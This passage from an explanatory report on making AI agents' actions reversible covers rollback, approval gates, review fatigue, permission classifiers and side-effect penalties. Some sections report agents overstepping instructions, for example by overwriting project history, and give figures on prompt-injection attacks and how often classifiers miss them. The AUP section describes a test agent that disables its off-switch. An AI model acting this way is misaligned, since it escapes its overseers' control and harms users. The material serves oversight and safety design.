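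Many agent programs can restore the agent itself to an earlier checkpoint. If the agent has already acted on the outside world, restoring it can cause it to repeat the action. Suppose it pays a supplier, crashes, and returns to a checkpoint from before the payment. It has no memory of paying, so it pays again. A conventional program would repeat the same request, which the bank might recognise as a duplicate, but a language model may write a new reference number. *ACRFence* (2026) surveyed 12 major agent frameworks and found that none ensured that a tool call takes effect exactly once. It proposes keeping a log of outside effects that survives the restore, so that the software can replay the recorded result instead of acting again.

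Other recent work concerns what the agent should remember after a rewind, since an agent that forgets everything may repeat the mistake that made the rewind necessary. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together but keeps notes from the failed attempts. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also uses a reviewing model to judge when an attempt has gone wrong. The method then searches for the latest checkpoint that does not contain the cause of the failure, so that the agent keeps as much good work as possible.

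Notes kept after a rewind must not describe the abandoned attempt as current. A note that "the archive folder needs a password" is still useful, but one that says "the file is now in the archive" has become false. Yu and colleagues report that average success rose by up to 6.57 percentage points. Their benchmarks let the software restore the whole environment, which a firm dealing with banks and customers cannot do.

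### What a restore can destroy

Even inside the firm, returning to an earlier state may do new damage. Waghmare and Sufi had a program edit a file, let a second writer change it, and then tried three ways of removing the first edit:

- A **snapshot** puts back the whole earlier file.
- A **guard** puts it back only if nobody has changed the file since.
- A **three-way merge** compares the earlier file, the agent's version and the current one, and removes only the agent's edit.

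| Later change by someone else | Snapshot | Guard | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| In another paragraph | Erases the later work | Leaves the file for a person | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later work |
| On the same line | Erases the later work | Leaves the file for a person | Leaves the file for a person |

Each result held for all four versions of the test file. In every case, the snapshot caused the problem by working as intended. The same can happen in ordinary use. *ACRFence* lists user reports that undo in the coding tool Cursor also reverted the work of unrelated agents.

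Documented undo commands were not always reliable either. Git, which keeps the history of software projects, records each new version as a commit. The documented way to undo a commit worked in ordinary cases. During an unfinished merge of two lines of work, however, it restored the files but lost the markers showing that a merge was in progress. If a colleague had made a later commit, the command went back one step, so it removed the colleague's commit from the current version and left the agent's in place.

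In SQLite, a small database program, the obvious way to undo creating a table is to delete it. If the table numbered its rows automatically, this left behind an empty internal table, which is probably harmless. But if a colleague had added a row in the meantime, deleting the table destroyed that row too. A test that only compared the database with its starting state would have passed, because the two looked exactly the same. For changed values, the safer method was to restore the old value only if the current one was still the one the agent had written. This preserved later changes in every test.

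Reopening a closed tab restored text from a plain text box in an unfinished web form in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. All three browsers lost text typed in an editor with formatting. When the page itself saved the draft after every change, all three recovered it in full.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these small, artificial cases to test particular claims, so the cases do not show how often recovery fails in practice. The changes also happened one after another. Simultaneous changes are harder to undo, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* warns that undoing one agent's work may require coordination with every other agent that was active at the time. STRATUS avoids this by locking the data while one agent works, but this makes the others wait.

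### The case for reversibility

Few researchers have made recovery a priority. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks and found that only 27, about 6%, offered any form of rollback. That count combines three different kinds of rollback, and the survey does not include every relevant work. It also covers research, so commercial products may do better or worse. Still, the survey found much more work on how agents gather and retrieve information than on how to correct it.

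Recovery deserves more attention partly because it doesn't depend on spotting the mistake in advance. An approval step protects the firm only if the person approving can see that the action is wrong. If the agent asks to delete the wrong customer's bookings because two customers have the same name, the request may look reasonable. If the firm still has a backup, it can restore the bookings when someone discovers the error the next morning.

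Reversibility may also allow an agent to do more on its own. STRATUS solved three times as many problems when it could undo a failed repair, and nobody had to approve each attempt. But this benefit depends heavily on the job. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary work, mostly in areas such as customer service and office tasks, under a policy that requires permission for actions that are hard to undo. The policy would have led to 1,904 permission requests. Saving copies of private files eliminated only one of them, because the agents rarely made changes that a copy could reverse. Backups should therefore give much less extra autonomy to an agent that mostly emails customers and takes payments than to one that edits internal documents.

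The most serious limit on reversibility as a goal is that a designer who concentrates on recovery may neglect disclosures and other harms that cannot be undone. An outbox gives people time to catch a mistake before release, but afterwards the firm can only apologize and issue refunds. Removing the agent's access to secrets and safety-critical actions protects better than any undo.

Stored copies also conflict with privacy. A customer may be entitled to have their record erased, but it survives in every backup, and each backup gives thieves another target. Ding and colleagues warn that a deleted record can live on in material derived from it, such as a summary in the agent's memory. Restoring a backup can also bring deleted data back. *ACRFence* cites a report that single-use access tokens reappeared after someone restored a snapshot of Vault, a program that stores secrets. The firm can keep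 a list of erasure requests, without the erased data, and apply it again after each restore. It can also encrypt each customer's data with a separate key and destroy the key on request. Shorter storage periods reduce the risk too, but give the firm less time to notice a mistake. Damage photographs and scans of driving licences will need different storage periods.

Another worry is that easy undo makes people and agents careless. Howell's overconfident children are a reason for concern, but playground behaviour is weak evidence about people who supervise software. STRATUS provides a little evidence about agents. The full version retried in more than 80% of the 13 problems, so its first plan worked in at most two. The version allowed only one attempt also solved two. First plans therefore don't seem to have been much worse when undo was available, but 13 problems are too few to settle the question,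 and the result isn't evidence about the people in charge.

Carelessness would do the most damage where people wrongly believe that an undo exists. A careless edit takes a few minutes to reverse if the undo works, but if the agent labels the edit "restorable" and the restore fails, the firm has relaxed its checks for no benefit. The danger is realistic, since Sufi disagreed with almost every "restorable" label he reviewed. A firm can use its own records to compare how many mistakes its agent and staff make before and after it introduces an undo button. If mistakes rise, it can keep the undo but bring back the earlier checks.

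### Testing the recovery

A backup that nobody has ever restored may be incomplete, out of date or unreadable. PocketOS had a usable backup, but it was three months old. A firm can check its backups with a restore drill, in which it deliberately damages a test copy of its system and then repairs it from the backup.

Engineers measure recovery by recovery time, which is how long the service takes to return, and recovery point, which is how far back the restored data goes and so how much work is lost. Suppose the rental firm makes a backup at 2 am each night. At 5 pm the agent deletes the day's bookings, an employee notices at 6 pm, and restoring and checking the data takes until 10 pm. The firm has been without its bookings for five hours and has lost 15 hours of changes. Faster computers would shorten the outage but would not recover any more bookings. To lose less data, the firm needs more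 frequent backups, and hourly ones would limit the loss to an hour of changes. Ding and colleagues found that research on long-running agents has not adopted these measures, even though they are standard for other computer systems.

A useful drill goes beyond restoring an untouched system:

1. Let the agent make a mistaken change in the test copy, and have a colleague do some legitimate work afterwards.
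2. Ask the person who would handle a real incident to repair the damage, using only the access they normally have.
3. Check that the mistake is gone and that the colleague's work is still there.
4. Cut the connection just after a test payment goes through, restart the agent, and check that it does not pay again.
5. Make one compensation fail, such as a refund, and check that somebody finds out.
6. Record the recovery time and the amount of data lost, and compare both with what the firm can tolerate.

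The firm should repeat the drill whenever it adds a tool or changes a supplier, because either can break an undo procedure that used to work. If a drill fails, the firm should treat the action as irreversible until a later drill succeeds.

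## Deciding when the system may act, wait or ask

Even after the designer has removed unnecessary access and added ways to recover, the agent's job still requires some irreversible actions. The car-rental agent has to email customers and occasionally delete records permanently. The designer can let it act immediately, make it wait, or make it ask a person first.

### The value of waiting

Economists first worked out the value of waiting for decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in a separate article the same year, studied projects that nobody can reverse. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the basic model. A planner can build on a piece of land now or leave it alone. The future benefits of building and of preserving are uncertain,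 but the planner will know them by the next period. Building now settles the matter for good, while a planner who waits can still choose either use. The advantage of choosing later is

option value = E[max(build, preserve)] − max(E[build], E[preserve])

where E means the average over everything that might happen. The first term is the average result if the planner learns the facts and then picks the better use. The second is the result of committing now to the use that looks better on average. The difference is never negative, because a planner who learns the facts can always ignore them. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, calls this quasi-option value and describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

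Suppose the rental agent wants to delete some old records, which would save the firm €100. There is a 10% chance that the firm will turn out to need them, in which case deleting them costs €2,000. The firm can find out by waiting a week, which costs €10. The table gives the average result of each choice, both for these records and for records that the firm has only a 0.1% chance of needing.

| Choice | 10% chance of needing the records | 0.1% chance |
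|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 100 − 0.1 × 2,000 = −€100 | 100 − 0.001 × 2,000 = €98 |
| Keep | €0 | €0 |
| Wait a week, then decide | 0.9 × 100 − 10 = €80 | 0.999 × 100 − 10 = €89.90 |

In the first case, the option value is €90 and waiting costs €10, so the agent should wait. In the second, it should delete the records at once. The two choices break even at a probability of about 0.5%. An agent that waited before every irreversible action would therefore waste money delaying the many that are almost certainly harmless.

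Fisher stresses that postponing a decision has value only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime. Suppose that if the firm needs the records, there is only a 50% chance that anyone asks for them within the week. If nobody asks, the probability that the firm needs them falls from 10% to about 5.3%. Deleting them would still lose about €5 on average, so the firm should keep them. It has then spent €10 on a delay that did not change its decision. The system should therefore use a delay to check, for example by asking the accountant whether the records are still needed.

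The model also assumes an all-or-nothing choice. If the agent can delete a small batch first and see whether anyone complains, the firm may learn more by acting than by waiting.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the basic argument. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, he recommends that regulators who know little about an irreversible harm buy an "option" to prevent it later. But he warns that sometimes every choice, including delay, risks irreversible harm. Suppose a fault has exposed the rental firm's old records to the internet, and there is a 10% chance that a thief copies them during the week, at a cost of €2,000. That risk lowers the value of waiting by €200, from €80 to −€120. Deleting at once, at −€100, is now better, and keeping the records exposed is worse than either.

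The best response in this case is a fourth option, taking the records offline, which stops the leak and destroys nothing. When both acting and waiting could do permanent harm, the designer should look for a reversible step that holds off both harms.

### A rule for approval gates

An approval gate is a point at which the agent must wait for permission. It delays the action, and the person who reviews the request is supposed to supply the information that makes the delay worthwhile. Whether a gate is worth having depends on four quantities:

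- e, the chance that the action is a mistake;
- L, the loss if a mistaken action goes ahead;
- c, the chance that the reviewer catches the mistake;
- k, the cost of asking.

Without the gate, the average loss per action is e × L. With it, the firm pays k every time and still suffers the mistakes that the reviewer misses, which comes to k + e × L × (1 − c). The second figure is smaller when

e × L × c > k

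so the agent should ask when the chance of error, times the loss, times the chance that the reviewer catches it, exceeds the cost of asking.

Suppose 2% of the rental agent's cancellations are mistakes, each mistake costs €500, and each approval request takes €1 of an employee's time. Without a gate, mistakes cost the firm an average of €10 per cancellation. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of them saves €8 per cancellation for €1 of time. A tired reviewer who catches only 5% saves 50 cents, so the firm loses €10.50 per cancellation, more than it would without the gate. The gate breaks even if the reviewer catches 10%.

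Asking for approval takes an employee's time, and the agent may sit idle for hours until somebody answers. Reviewers also refuse some correct actions. Each extra request can make reviewers less attentive to all the others, so requiring approval for trivial actions weakens the review of serious ones.

A gate can pass this test and still not be good enough. If a mistaken cancellation cost €100,000, even the tired reviewer would save €100 for each €1 spent, but the average loss would still be €1,900 per cancellation. No firm should accept that loss, and it should either take the action away from the agent or make the action recoverable.

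In a long task, the designer must also decide how many steps the agent may take before checking with the user. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise commercial agents. When the result was wrong, most went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from there. Frequent checks take time, but if the agent checks rarely, the user has more steps to search after an error and the agent has more work to redo.

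The researchers turned this into a model that places the checks to minimise the user's expected time. It uses each step's chance of success and the time needed to check, search and redo. In one example, the first two of five steps succeed only 70% of the time and the later ones 85% to 90%. Once the first step is confirmed, the model places user checks after the second and third steps, then lets the agent finish the last two before the next check.

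In a test with 48 people and simulated agents, checks placed by the model cut completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the people preferred them. But the model assumes that the agent can redo any step. It would let the rental agent send a wrong email and be checked only afterwards, so irreversible steps need a separate check beforehand.

### How often a guard would ask

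The 1,209 harmless runs that Waghmare and Sufi replayed came from a set of 2,158 runs by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the other 949, the testers had planted an attacker's instructions in material the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 of these, and Waghmare and Sufi could link the success to a particular action in 29 of the 47. They then worked out where each of several policies would have paused the agent.

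| Policy | Attack actions paused, out of 29 | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before anything that changes data | 18 | 1,895 |
| Waghmare and Sufi's guard | 29 | 1,904 |

The guard asks before any action in classes R2 to R4, including calls it puts in R4 because they could leak data the agent has read. In this test, it paused 11 more attack actions than the simpler rule only because it assumes that opening a web page can expose data. That assumption is sensible for an agent that can open any address, because the agent can leak a secret by putting it in the address of a page it requests. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web pages as ordinary reading instead, the guard paused 18 actions, the same as the simpler rule.

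The guard would have asked for permission on more than a fifth of all tool calls in the harmless runs. Of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request. The replay counts only the guard's pauses, so it cannot show how many of the 29 attack actions a person would have refused, and the evidence on how often people refuse such requests is discouraging.

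### Approving without reading

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people using the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of how carefully people review requests, because most are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve those too. The company therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command.

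The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. On the cancellation figures above, a gate can be worth its cost at the higher rate but not at the lower one. If reviewers of the 29 attack actions in Waghmare and Sufi's replay refused at the testers' average rate, they would refuse about four of them.

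Anthropic had a reason to welcome this result, since it was about to replace most of these requests with an automatic check. The testers were also working in a practice environment, where they had nothing of their own to lose. People might be more careful with their own projects, but other evidence suggests that many are not. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking.

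Software workers describe the same habit. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 of them how they handle approval requests. Just under half said they read them carefully, a third that they skim them, and a fifth that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and people probably understate this about themselves. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Still, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain more privileges, so their attention depends partly on risk.

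Fatigue cannot be the whole explanation. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants supervised it in one of three ways:

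| Method | Average number of requests | Share of requested out-of-task actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| The participant decides on every action | 18 | 40% |
| A model lets some actions through and asks about the rest | 10 | 46% |
| The participant first sets rules for four kinds of action | 11 | 67% |

If too many requests were the only problem, the first group would have been the least careful. The third group's rules also decided little in advance, because participants chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules they set. Setting rules may have made them feel protected, though Yan did not test this. Some approvals were probably deliberate, since most people in every group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. But 17 of the 23 people in the third group who saw a request to read their private messages approved it, although the task did not need it and few people intend to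 allow that.

Reviews can also be poor because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without looking for evidence against it. Sending reviewers fewer requests helps with fatigue but may not reduce this bias, which can affect even a rested reviewer with a single request to answer.

### Letting a classifier decide

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's plans have used auto mode, in which a classifier model answers most permission requests in the user's place by allowing or blocking the action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design. Claude can read files and edit those within the project without a check, since users can review and reverse the edits. Other actions go to the classifier, which makes a quick first pass that errs towards blocking, then a slower second pass that reconsiders whatever the first one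 flagged.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. It also does not see the files or web pages the agent has read, which makes it harder for an attacker to influence it through instructions planted there. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

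When Anthropic tested an early version of the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff's agents, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be a good deal higher or lower. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

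In the later experiment with paid testers, Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.0%. The testers caught about 15% of the commands it blocked but only six, or about 5%, of the 116 it missed, so the commands the classifier missed also tended to be harder for people to catch. Adding a typical human reviewer to the classifier would have raised the total only to 89.6%.

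The company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and another model graded the harm.

Classifiers like this one judge a command by its text, which may not reveal what the command does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "clean" command, meant to clear out old build files before recompiling a program. Each project defines "clean" for itself, so the command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. The paper's system, Caper, first runs the command in a sealed-off copy of the project and records which files it changed, which secrets it read and which connections it tried to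 make. A model compares these effects with the user's request, and the software then keeps or discards the changes.

Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems, including Claude Code's auto mode. On the SABER tasks for coding agents, harm occurred in 6.7% of runs with Caper and in at least 14.8% with each of the others. The researchers also built 102 tasks that hide the harm inside a tool with an innocent name. Caper let harm through in 7.8% of these cases, compared with at least 35.3% for the existing systems. It wrongly blocked 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. The researchers designed the 102 tasks to expose the weakness that Caper fixes, so the gap would be smaller in ordinary work.

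A system can rehearse only those effects that stay inside the copy. Caper cuts off the network, so it can show that a program tried to contact an outside address but cannot test a payment or an email. It would therefore help a coding agent far more than it would help the rental agent.

On present evidence, a classifier is better than a person as the first reviewer of frequent, routine actions. It works as well on the thousandth request as on the first, and because each check takes so few resources, the approval rule supports using it for almost every action. It is a poor choice as the only safeguard against rare actions that could cause very large losses, since it missed between a tenth and a fifth of dangerous actions in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

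The person then sees only the requests that the classifier refers to them, which helps only if they review those requests carefully. In Yan's second group, the model correctly referred all seven out-of-task actions to participants, who still approved 46% of them.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job or loan applicants. It would probably not cover the rental agent unless the firm used the agent to assess customers' creditworthiness.

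The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its setting, and the provider can build them in or specify them for the organisation that uses the system. Those in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
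- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output.

The people overseeing the system must be able to stop it. If the system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The Act was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI built into regulated products such as lifts from 2 August 2027. In 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

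A provider could meet Article 14 without requiring approval of every action, by monitoring the system well and having the power to override it. For a fast-moving agent, this may protect people better than a stream of approval requests. A provider that relies on approval still has to make the oversight effective, and should be able to show how often its reviewers catch planted mistakes. Oversight of irreversible actions has to come beforehand, because the power to reverse an output is of little use once such an action has been taken.

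### What a good request shows

Many approval requests don't give the reviewer enough information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 31 of its 290 incidents partly to prompts that showed a command instead of its effect on the user's files. Even an exact description of the next step can mislead the reviewer. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices.

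Hossain and colleagues propose that a request do four things:

1. Quote the user's original restriction.
2. State the exact action, taken from the system's own records instead of the agent's description.
3. Explain in one statement what the action would do, given the steps that led to it.
4. Link each claim to the evidence, and say where evidence is missing.

They tested this with 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each group of 20 saw a different kind of request.

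| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The same, with the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Organising those facts may have helped further, but the interval runs from 20 percentage points better than the log to four points worse. In the hardest cases, where the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people still approved seven of 30 requests with each format.

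The volunteers also had an advantage over real reviewers, because half of the requests they saw were unsafe. A reviewer who sees one bad request in a thousand will have stopped expecting it. The best format also takes twice as long to read as the worst, so a firm's reviewers will have time for it only if the firm first cuts the number of requests.

When the rental agent asks an employee to approve a cancellation, "Run cancel_booking on 4471?" is a poor request. In a better one, the agent would say that it wants to cancel Ms Ortiz's booking for Friday at 9 am, that the firm told it to cancel only unpaid bookings, and that she paid on Tuesday, with a link to the payment. It would add that the branch has no other car free that day, so an employee would have to ring other branches to restore the booking. Salerno and colleagues likewise recommend that requests show whether an action can be reversed.

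The reviewer needs useful ways to respond to a request, as well as useful facts about it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that let people attach comments to an approval or approve a whole plan at once. People seem to read plans more critically, since Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of its individual requests. But a plan to "tidy the bookings" doesn't show which ones the agent will cancel, so irreversible steps still need their own requests.

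Salerno and colleagues also want people to be able to refuse either a single action or the whole approach. If an employee can only refuse to cancel Ms Ortiz's booking, the agent may then propose cancelling someone else's. Approval should cover only the exact action the reviewer saw, so if the booking number changes afterwards, the agent should have to ask again.

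## Training agents to avoid side effects they cannot undo

Unlike access limits, backups and approval gates, training changes the agent itself, so that it prefers the harmless way of doing a job even when nothing would stop it from doing damage. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers tried to produce this preference with general formulas. Developers of today's language models use written guidance and rewards for careful behaviour, and they test how often the models still do damage.

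### A box in a corner

Most early research used reinforcement learning to train simple agents in small simulated worlds. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) is a set of such worlds, including one based on the puzzle game Sokoban. The agent has to cross a grid to reach a goal, and a box blocks its way. The agent can push the box but cannot pull it. It earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one for every move.

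The shortest route takes five moves and pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays for good. A second route takes seven moves and pushes the box sideways, to a place from which the agent could push it back. The short route earns 45 points and the long one 43. The test also has a second score that the agent never sees. It deducts 10 points if the box ends up in a corner and 5 if it ends up against a wall, so the short route is worth only 35.

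An agent trained on the visible reward takes the short route because it earns two more points, and nothing in that reward depends on where the box ends up. A designer could add a penalty for this box, but a real workplace contains too many things to list. Researchers therefore looked for a penalty that a program could calculate without a list.

### Learning the way back

One approach is to train the agent to undo its own work. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained two policies, or rules for choosing actions, side by side on simulated robots. The first policy attempts the task, and the second tries to return everything to the starting state. Before the first policy takes an action *a* in a state *s*, the program estimates how well the second could still do its job afterwards. It blocks the action and starts the reset if

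Q_reset(s, a) < Q_min

Q_reset is the total reward that the reset policy is expected to earn after the action. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, Q_reset is the probability that the reset will succeed. A threshold of 0.4 blocks any action that leaves less than a 40% chance of a successful reset.

In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78%, and the agent needed no more steps to solve the task. Compared with ordinary training, a simulated arm that pushed a puck needed half as many manual resets, and a simulated running robot on a cliff needed about a tenth as many.

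The agent can recognise a state it cannot undo only after it has entered a similar one. This does no harm in a simulation, but the car-rental agent would have to destroy some photographs to learn that deletion is permanent. The method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, so breaking a wine glass counts the same as pushing a block out of reach. Because it compares everything with the starting state, it suits only tasks that the agent can finish and then reverse.

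### Relative reachability, with one penalty worked out

The starting state is a poor guide even in the box world. If the agent pushes the box sideways, it can push the box back, but it then stands on the other side of the box. Both routes therefore lose the exact starting arrangement and incur the same penalty for losing it, so the agent takes the short one.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead measured how many situations an action puts out of reach. They define the reachability of state *y* from state *x* as

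R(x; y) = γᴺ

where N is the number of steps the quickest route takes and γ is a number slightly below 1, so that distant states count for less. A state that the agent can never reach counts as 0. (In a world with chance events, R is an average.) The penalty compares the current state *s* with a baseline state *s′*:

d(s; s′) = average over all states y of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

The agent then earns its task reward minus β × d, where β sets how much side effects matter.

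Suppose that only the position of the box matters, and that it can be in the middle, at the side or in the corner. One push takes it from the middle to either of the other places, and one push returns it from the side to the middle. Nothing moves it out of the corner. With γ = 0.9, and with doing nothing as the baseline, the calculation is:

| Position to reach | If the agent does nothing | After a push to the side | Loss | After a push into the corner | Loss |
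|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Side | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Corner | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average loss (d)** | | | **0.063** | | **0.633** |

The push into the corner carries ten times the penalty of the push to the side. The short route earns a reward of 45 and the long route earns 43, so the long route is better when 0.57 × β is greater than 2, or when β is above about 3.5.

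In the full box world, the agents that Krakovna and colleagues trained with this penalty almost always took the safe route. A large enough task reward can still outweigh the penalty, so an agent asked to make an omelette can still break eggs. The researchers chose β by trying eight values between 0.1 and 300 and keeping whichever did best on the hidden score. The penalty was meant for designers who have no such score, and they would have to guess.

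The exact calculation also requires knowing how reachable each state is from every other. A world with a thousand states has about a million pairs of states to check, and a company's computer system has far more states than that.

### The baseline problem

Every penalty for change needs a baseline to compare the world with. If that baseline is the starting state, which is the obvious choice, the agent can be penalized for changes it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the dish, the starting state cannot be restored, so an agent penalized for every lost option takes the dish off the belt and blocks a change that the customer wanted.

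A better baseline might be the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. The customer then gets the sushi, because that would have happened anyway. But in a second test, the agent is rewarded for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt and break. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the intact vase counts as a side effect. To undo that side effect, the agent collects its reward, then puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break.

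The third option, the stepwise baseline, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized only once for moving the vase and has no reason to put it back. The table shows how agents using relative reachability scored under each baseline. A score of 1 means the best behaviour, and 0 means the harmful behaviour the test was built to reveal.

| Test | No penalty | Starting state | Never having acted | Doing nothing at this step |
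|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | High | High |
| Vase | 0.98 | High | 0 | High |
| Box | 0 | High | High | High |

In the sushi and vase tests, an agent whose side-effect penalty used the wrong baseline did much worse than one with no penalty, because the badly designed penalty itself caused the harm.

The stepwise baseline can also miss damage that happens after an action ends. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is intact when the action ends, and by the time it breaks, doing nothing would not save it. The program can compare the predicted results of each choice, but this does not cover every case. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to open a door to leave the house. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase and breaks it. The agent is penalized for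 the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. From then on a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

They recommend going back to the second baseline, which gives the agent a reason to close the door but also led it to put the rescued vase back on the belt. In the 2018 tests, the agent did not put the vase back if the penalty counted only permanent losses, but such a penalty does not count reversible damage. An agent should reverse its own effects in the door case but not in the vase case, because of what people wanted in each.

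Doing nothing can also be a dangerous baseline for measuring side effects. If an agent driving a car on a winding road stopped acting at any moment, the car would crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee over the seats would not count as a side effect.

The 2020 paper also argues that side effects matter because people will want other things done later in the same place. Its agent earns extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable, but only those that would have been achievable if it had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a world without chance events, this reward never gives the agent a reason to interfere.

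### Attainable utility preservation

Relative reachability treats every state as equally worth reaching. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

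R is the task reward, Qᵢ is how much of goal *i* the agent could achieve after the action, and ∅ means doing nothing, so the baseline is stepwise. The weight λ has the same role as β. The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, partly so that an agent does not benefit from avoiding its own shutdown.

The extra goals are random. This works because damage tends to interfere with many goals at once. For example, a broken machine can't make any of its possible products, including the one the designer wanted. The researchers normally used 30 random goals, but five were enough.

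The agent had to avoid a different mistake in each of five small test worlds: trapping a crate, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on its belt, and stopping a pallet unrelated to its task. An agent with no penalty failed three of the tests. An agent with the penalty and an accurate model of its world passed all five. A simpler version, which looked only one step ahead, disabled the off-switch because the effect of doing so came later.

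Turner and colleagues expected that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the same baseline and counted gains. The choice of baseline therefore seems to matter more than the choice between states and goals.

The weight λ again has to be set carefully. When the agent reaches its goal, the test ends and it can no longer pursue anything else, so the fraction in the formula equals 1 and finishing the job is worth 1 − λ. At the usual setting of 0.67, the agent still gains 0.33 by finishing. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes because it would lose by doing so.

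In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die. The agent can ruin a pattern just by walking past it. With a single extra goal, generated automatically from random exploration, the agent caused between 28% and about 75% of the side effects of an ordinary agent, depending on the task. In the one task where the surroundings changed at random, it caused 39% of the side effects and earned 111% of the reward. In another task, it earned less reward than the ordinary agent.

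An agent trained with a cruder penalty, for any difference from the starting state, caused even fewer side effects in two tasks where nothing but the agent moved. In the changing world, it wandered and usually earned nothing, another example of the baseline problem. The researchers tested their agents on the same levels used for training, and they note that an agent can still make serious mistakes while it learns.

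### Reversibility from the order of events

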